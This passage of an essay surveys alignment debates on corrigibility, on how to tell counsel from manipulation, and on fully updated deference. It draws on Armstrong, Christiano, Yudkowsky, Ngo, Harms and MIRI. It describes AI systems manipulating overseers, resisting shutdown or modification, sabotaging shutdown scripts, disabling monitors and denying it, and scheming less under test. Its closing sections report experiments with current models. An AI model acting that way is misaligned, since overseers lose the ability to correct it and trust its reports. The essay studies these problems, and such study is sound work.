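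Harms's reply permits ordinary information, but it also permits the kind of manipulation that matters most for shutdown. When the AI reminds Ana of the forty complaints at five in the morning, it changes her decision without changing what she cares about. She still wants safe water and a quiet manager. The reply also compares her values with what they would have been had the AI done nothing, and that baseline includes other people's influence. If a salesman is trying to change her values, an AI that protects her moves them away from the baseline.

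A more ambitious baseline is what the person would conclude alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Influence would count as counsel if it moved the person towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moved them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth exploring but wonders whether such reflection has a definite result, whether people would be happy with that result, and whether someone given infinite time would go mad.

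Armstrong had reached a similar standard in *The limits of corrigibility*, using the example of a valet whose ageing billionaire employer is dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family albums but has no time to look through them all, so the valet can sway him by choosing which photographs go on top. A representative selection seems fair. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after a rather manipulative conversation. A standard based only on where the person ends up seems to permit that conversation.

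Armstrong was willing to judge by outcomes because listing forbidden methods looked hopeless to him. An AI can learn to avoid tricks, threats and slanted information, but this is pointless if it can still convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Judging by outcomes requires the AI to work out what the person truly values, or at least a range of acceptable answers. Armstrong asks why an AI that can do this should not simply pursue those values, in which case corrigibility adds little.

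A commenter on Byrnes's review describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center to have a person's many possible future selves judge an AI's actions. The AI acts only if they approve on the whole, including those who would exist if it had acted differently. An advertisement might persuade everyone who sees it to fill the world with paperclips, but most of the future selves would never see it. They could ask an honest AI what showing the advertisement would lead to, and they would reject it.

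The proposal still needs weights for the person's possible future selves. Suppose that one experience would make a person care one unit more about cats, and that no experience would have the opposite effect. If the future selves who had the experience count as much as those who did not, the person should care half a unit more. Different weights would give different answers, as they did with the beliefs in Ana's report.

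### An AI with no stake in the conclusion

Byrnes rejects the idea that an AI could avoid manipulating people by supplying relevant information without aiming at any particular conclusion, though he finds that it fits human intuitions well. Such an AI wouldn't mind whether Ana approved the new schedule, so it would have no reason to prefer the tuned report. But Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths and explain them to people, and an AI with no interest in the result would explain them poorly. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and looks for a better explanation, which means caring what the student ends up believing. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so the teacher also shapes what the student wants.

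One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to reach a particular verdict. If people understood an argument and still rejected it, the AI wouldn't press them further. This answers much of the objection, because a teacher can want students to understand the case for a position without wanting them to adopt it. But it doesn't settle which arguments the AI should present, and Ana could understand every word of the selective report.

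Another commenter proposed asking whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments until each person does, whatever they cared about before. People who want different things tend to make different choices when they get honest advice. Auditors could check across thousands of conversations whether people who want different things keep making the same choice, but this is little help in judging a single conversation, and well-informed people sometimes agree without being manipulated.

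### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes but sets no threshold. The approval experiment suggests that each axis would be hard to use as a boundary. For example, the training gave the model an incentive to please every user, including the 98% it treated properly, so incentive alone does not identify the users it manipulated.

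Williams and colleagues looked for intent by having the model write out its reasoning where users could not see it. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often showed willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

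The model was covert because its messages didn't reveal these tendencies, but a good teacher also adapts to each student without announcing it. Other language models could recognize harm in the therapy and political conversations but often missed it in the bookings and the advice. Harm is also too narrow a test for overseers, because an AI that manipulates Ana into a decision that turns out well has still taken the decision from her.

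### Letting people judge for themselves

If no outside standard works, the AI could rely on what the people concerned would object to. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers that it wants him to believe X, he can tell it to stop. If it hides its aim, further questions should expose an inconsistency unless it constructs elaborate lies, which would be a far more blatant failure. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead too. A scheming valet could truthfully say that he was helping his employer to write the will as well as he could.

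Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a harder case, in which the AI is honest but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to lay out the arguments for and against X, answers every question truthfully, and leaves the user convinced of something wrong. Christiano answered that people can also go wrong when they reason alone, and that he wanted an AI that changes users' values only in the ways they want. Wei Dai pointed out that users may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, and that the AI's own tendencies would then determine how they change.

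Byrnes adds that people would have to judge an influence in advance, because someone who has been brainwashed is glad of it afterwards. Even then, an AI with a strong goal of its own might gradually shift the standards by which people judge, and regard this as helpful counsel. Byrnes attributes the difficulty to intuitions about free will. People call someone manipulated when they trace his action to another person's will instead of his own, and they treat a will as uncaused. An AI that predicts people well would see causes behind all their choices, so it might not find the distinction useful.

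Several commenters thought this too pessimistic, and John Wentworth argued that a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists. Another commenter described deception, without mentioning free will, as one party telling another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead to false beliefs and to actions that serve the first party. This description would cover the selective report if it left Ana with a false belief about the pumps, but not the tuned report if she believed only true things after reading it.

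Yudkowsky's own answer to the valet was that an AI may sometimes have no corrigible action available, and can then only say so. A definition of corrigibility therefore doesn't have to identify a corrigible action in every case. But a powerful AI influences people through almost everything it does, and it might have to decline to act so often that it would be of little use.

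## Whether deference to overseers has a simple core

An AI might not need a definition of manipulation if it had the right attitude to the people who built it. A new employee who suspects they have misunderstood the job wants the manager to find out what they are getting wrong, so they don't need a list of forbidden tricks. Yudkowsky calls building an AI with this attitude the "hard problem of corrigibility".

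Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that shares its programmers' view that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything drastic or strange without asking first. If its calculations gave some action an enormous utility, it would suspect the calculations were wrong and show them to the programmers.

The AI would also distrust its own forecast of what its overseers would say. Suppose the waterworks AI is 99% sure that Ana would approve a new dosing schedule. It still asks her, because the same possibly faulty system produced both the schedule and the forecast.

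### Why uncertainty about the goal is not enough

Arbital points out that an AI can be unsure of its utility function and still act as single-mindedly as if it were sure. Uncertainty is the obvious way to make an AI humble, but in the simplest version the agent gives each candidate function a probability, averages over them, and takes the action with the highest average.

A designer could instead tell the agent that the right function depends on something in the outside world, the programmers. The agent would then treat them as a source of information, and a sufficiently advanced agent learns the most by taking them apart molecule by molecule. It then updates on what it learned and carries on without them. Soares gives a similar example in the log of Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion: an AI destroys someone's brain to scan it, then ignores the person's coworkers when they protest, because it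 has already learned from the scan anything it could learn from them.

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at Berkeley, has a more careful proposal, the assistance game. The AI tries to maximize a human's utility function, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what the human does. If the human reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the AI has misjudged what they want, so the AI has a reason to let them switch it off.

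Yudkowsky objects that this reason runs out, and he calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose learning process is slightly wrong, so that it ends up wanting paperclips in humans' favorite color. Suppose the AI thinks blue and red are equally likely. Using invented numbers, say a world full of paperclips is worth 100 to the AI if the color is right and nothing if it is wrong, so acting at once is worth 50. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will fill the world with things they like, many of them in their favorite color. That outcome is worth 60 to the AI, so it prefers shutdown to guessing.

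But the AI does better by staying on, asking people what their favorite color is, and then making the paperclips. That is worth 100, minus a small penalty for asking and staying on. An AI that assigns probability p to its best guess expects 100p from acting on it, so it prefers shutdown to acting only while p is below 0.6. Each answer it gets raises p. Meanwhile, it can stay on without using force by reassuring anyone who is about to switch it off.

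The objection assumes that the AI can become certain and still be wrong. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah granted that such an AI would eventually stop accepting correction, but he saw no reason it would not have learned what people want by then. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows a set of starting assumptions from which an AI would reliably learn this, and that anyone who had one would not need a corrigible AI. Soares added that corrigibility is for surviving a failure to get the job right the first time.

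*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a different defense from Russell. He argued that a rule for learning human values is progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress on finding the square root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would almost certainly be much simpler than the values themselves. But if the rule is faulty, the AI pursues whatever it has learned, and if the rule is perfect, the AI still doesn't let anyone shut it down. Russell also maintained that the AI would allow the shutdown, because it starts from weak assumptions and becomes confident only gradually. Gradual learning protects people as long as the AI has something left to learn, but it doesn't help if the truth was never among the possibilities the AI considered.

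### A core that aliens could share

Arbital suggests a principle that might give an AI the desired kind of doubt, which it could not resolve by gathering more data. Under this principle, the AI would reason as if it were being built by an outside force that may have made design errors but can correct them by observing and acting, "if not manipulated or disassembled".

The closing condition is meant to exclude ways an AI could defeat correction. It is easy enough to tell whether an AI has disassembled somebody. But to tell whether it has manipulated Ana, the AI must already know which ways of influencing her leave her able to correct it. The principle relies on this distinction, which nobody has managed to define.

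Arbital's main reason for hope is that corrigibility may have a compact core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. If so, aliens who wanted a corrigible AI would be looking for the same core, and so would an AI building another AI. Arbital suggests that an AI could learn this core by imagining that it is prone to various errors and is building a smaller AI, then asking how it would want that AI to behave.

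Alien engineers presumably couldn't correct their AI either if they were taken apart. The concept of manipulation is less likely to carry over to aliens. Judging the three reports to Ana required deciding which of her beliefs matter and whether it is fair to frighten her, and aliens might consider fear a good reason to approve a plan. If judging manipulation requires human values, then the core of deference depends on those values.

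A designer could try to keep the principle simple by defining it by the overseers' own standards. "Do not influence them in ways they would object to" is the same rule for humans and aliens. But the AI then has to learn what its overseers object to, and it may get this wrong. Once it is sure it knows what Ana objects to, it has no reason to listen when she objects to something else, which is the problem of fully updated deference again. Arbital doesn't address this.

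Yudkowsky has said in an online comment that the core is probably simpler than the whole of human value, but very hard to find or to reproduce by training on human-labeled examples. Arbital warns that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the same principle once it is more intelligent and do something extreme. Arbital therefore recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning, with the core as a second line of defense.

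### Obedience against paperclips

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought deference might come more easily than this. In a September 2021 debate with Ngo about the difficulty of alignment, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything he said as his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular doubts.

Ngo suggested that obedience is as plausible a rough goal for a mind as maximizing paperclips. He expected that rewarding obedience across a large amount of training data would make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought this would be a good start. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but they ended up wanting things that used to go along with it. Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't have understood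 genetic fitness, so it is unsurprising that they didn't aim at it. He said the substitute goal he had seen people discuss most was that an AI may learn to do whatever earns a high rating instead of what the person wants. Such an AI would have a reason to manipulate whoever gives the ratings.

Yudkowsky said that training an AI to make paperclips would be easier than training it to obey, even if training instilled exactly the goal the developers intended. He asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. People who don't trust an official give him rules instead of a goal. The goal might fit in a sentence, but rules that reliably produced the same result would need an entry for almost every situation, because the world is complicated.

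The comparison is convincing against a list of forbidden manipulations, which would have to be just as long. It is weaker against Ngo's proposal, because he had in mind a single high-level goal, not a rulebook. The conversation stopped for the night before Yudkowsky explained why obedience itself is unnatural. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the debate, commented that people like others to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to trust, and that they gladly accept some loss of competence in return.

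Three days later, Yudkowsky said that practice might be the only way to convey why corrigibility is "unnatural". People would have to try repeatedly to design an agent that lets them press a shutdown button without trying to make them press it, and see each attempt fail. They would then have to work through why Russell's approach fails too. He admitted that he didn't know which exercises to set.

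The claim is hard for an outsider to assess because it depends on the experience of the people who tried. Soares told Shah and Yudkowsky that MIRI had tried and failed to show that the conflict between corrigibility and effective planning was only superficial. Another researcher has objected in an online discussion that a few attempts, some only hours long, are little evidence of how hard the problem is. MIRI's published failures, including the shutdown theorems, concern agents that maximize expected utility, and critics doubt that powerful AIs have to be agents of that kind.

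### Plans that work around people

Ngo also asked about an AI that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that it would still be dangerous, even if it didn't select plans for their effect on the reader. His reason was that a plan that would achieve something difficult has to steer events towards a particular result.

In reply, Ngo wondered whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would not treat these as fundamental categories. Yudkowsky said that the line between them is sharp in people's picture of the world, but not in the world itself or in the AI's picture of it. For an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, an instruction to a machine and a misleading remark to an engineer are both outputs that lead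 to paperclips. He added that if a system able to design molecular machines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, that would be far too much.

This is the closest Yudkowsky comes in these conversations to saying that there is no natural distinction between informing and manipulating. His claim is about how an AI would represent its own actions. Ngo replied that training might still produce a rough separation, much as humans have a significant internal split between moving around and thinking, even though the two aren't fundamentally different kinds of action.

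Soares later explained the wider point by comparing planning to aiming a laser at a distant target. The planner has to refocus the beam when fog scatters it and redirect it when mirrors deflect it. Shutting the AI down is like fog, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. Overseers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause. The waterworks AI, for example, has to keep the water flowing despite burst pipes and power cuts. Ana's decision to press the button would also stop the water, and talking her out of it is an easy way to prevent that. Yudkowsky approved of the analogy and said it conveyed why corrigibility runs contrary to powerful planning, rather than merely being missing from it.

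The analogy shows that someone has to build in the exception on purpose, but not that it can't be done. Ngo proposed systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties, not just plans that lead to certain outcomes, and deference to a user could be one of those properties. Shah asked Soares and Yudkowsky whether they, with enhanced intelligence, could plan how to help an alien civilization while remaining corrigible to it. Both said they could, but wouldn't want to. Soares then granted that having a powerful optimizer that only produced plans for corrigibly attaining a given goal would solve most of the alignment problem. So a capable mind can find corrigible plans, but Soares and Yudkowsky think giving it the motive to look for them is hard.

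### Whether other motives already supply it

By contrast, almost any goal gives an AI a motive to manipulate people. In a chat from September 2021, published that November, Yudkowsky listed manipulating humans and concealing the manipulation as convergent strategies, meaning strategies that are useful for almost any goal. An AI that learned to manipulate people would therefore also have a reason to hide that it had.

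One reader of that chat replied that removing the incentive to manipulate might add very little to the description of an AI's goal if the AI already understands the world well. People seem to have no trouble adding "without manipulation" to an objective. This is a fair point about how much a designer would have to specify, but people understand the phrase because they share most of their judgments about it, and they still argue about hard cases. Utility indifference removes one incentive with a short formula, but it leaves the agent free to flatter people for other purposes.

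John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that a capable mind will already have something like the missing concept. A general mind divides a large problem among its parts, and a part that deceived the others or wrecked what they needed would spoil the overall solution. So the parts must avoid manipulating one another, and the mind might treat people the same way.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes groups their essay with proposals to limit an AI's impact. He objects that such proposals can't separate counsel from manipulation, because both change a person's goals. That doesn't quite address the point about a mind's parts, but his reply to a similar idea from Jacob Cannell does this better. Cannell expected AIs to work out for themselves what it means not to be manipulated. Byrnes answers that an AI that wants paperclips would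 resist manipulation only in the trivial sense that there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People are still finding out what they want, and when they object to manipulation, they object to some kinds of interference with that process. Parts of a mind that have fixed tasks wouldn't need a concept of such interference.

### Whether training can come close enough

Yudkowsky told Shah that he expects "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail" when an AI moves from safe training tasks to dangerous work. Soares argued that this is because every training task rewards the habits of thought that make an AI effective, while the values people want it to have are much further removed from the training. Shah doubted that they are so far removed, since text on the internet is full of human values and people's feedback expresses them quite directly. He claimed only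 that failure is less certain than Yudkowsky believes, not that training would make AIs safe.

Christiano argued in his 2017 post on corrigibility that training need not succeed completely. In his view, an AI that has learned its overseers' preferences even roughly will know that they want to be able to correct it, so it will help them find its remaining faults and become more corrigible over time. He compared this to a broad basin, in which anything that lands near the middle rolls towards it.

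In 2024, Harms built on the same idea by proposing that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argued that most goals give an agent a reason to resist changes to them, but corrigibility is a rare exception. He also argued that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so training has a better chance of getting close to it. If developers add other goals, the AI has something to protect from its overseers. Harms concedes that an agent that is only slightly corrigible might try to remove its own corrigibility. He also accepts that if an overseer asked for a bioweapon, a corrigible AI would check that the overseer understood the consequences, then build it if the overseer insisted.

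The basin works only if overseers notice what is wrong, so it helps least with manipulation. If an AI is a little too slow to shut down, somebody will notice and the AI will help fix the problem. But an AI that is a little too willing to manage its overseers' impressions may leave them thinking there is nothing to fix.

The argument also assumes that training brings the AI close to the middle of the basin. If training instead produces the substitute goal that Ngo named, the AI wants high ratings and has a reason to hide its faults from the people who rate it.

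### Evidence from current models

MIRI restated its position in 2025, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems means finding routes around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. It argues that training is likely to produce brittle imitations of corrigibility that look right in tests but fail as the AI becomes more capable. A model that has learned from human text might also be playing the part of a corrigible AI. MIRI predicts that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably break one or both properties.

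A critic replied that the behavior of current models is already evidence against this view. According to an Arbital page, an AI should be expected by default to start looking for ways to prevent its own shutdown once it understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers are agents it can model, and that it is part of a complicated world. The critic argued that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to meet these conditions, yet nobody expects it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. The critic also cited follow-up research on the 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted modification. Other models of similar ability didn't resist, and the researchers found that lack of capability was mostly not the reason.

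The critic's other example was a Palisade Research experiment in which models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described an investigation that traced the sabotage to confusion about the task. The models had math problems to finish, and they stopped resisting when they were told that allowing the shutdown mattered more. A Palisade employee answered that confusion doesn't explain everything. In Palisade's own tests, some models resisted even after many explicit instructions, and resistance became more common when Palisade moved the instructions to the developer's prompt, which should carry more authority.

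Another commenter objected that a model that understood its situation would also understand that hacking Anthropic wouldn't work. The objection is reasonable, but it makes MIRI's view harder to test, because good behavior then counts as evidence that the model is waiting for a better opportunity.

A 2026 coding test in *Corrigibility Transformation* gives some support to both sides. Models usually disabled a monitor that could shut them down, which is evidence against the claim that current models have no such problem. But changing their instructions almost eliminated the behavior, which fits the critic's view that the problem is easy to fix.

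An agent can also undermine its overseers without resisting shutdown. Suppose a safety monitor is slowing down a coding agent's routine job, so the agent switches the monitor off and later denies it. A test that looks only for resistance to shutdown would miss this, even though the agent has disabled a safety measure and deceived the people in charge. The laser analogy predicts this kind of failure, because the agent treats a safeguard as another obstacle to its task.

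Good behavior in tests is also hard to interpret. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's restatement quoted research on scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that developers didn't intend. The researchers found that models can recognize when they are being tested, and that they scheme less when they are more aware of it. Training meant to reduce scheming also increased this awareness.
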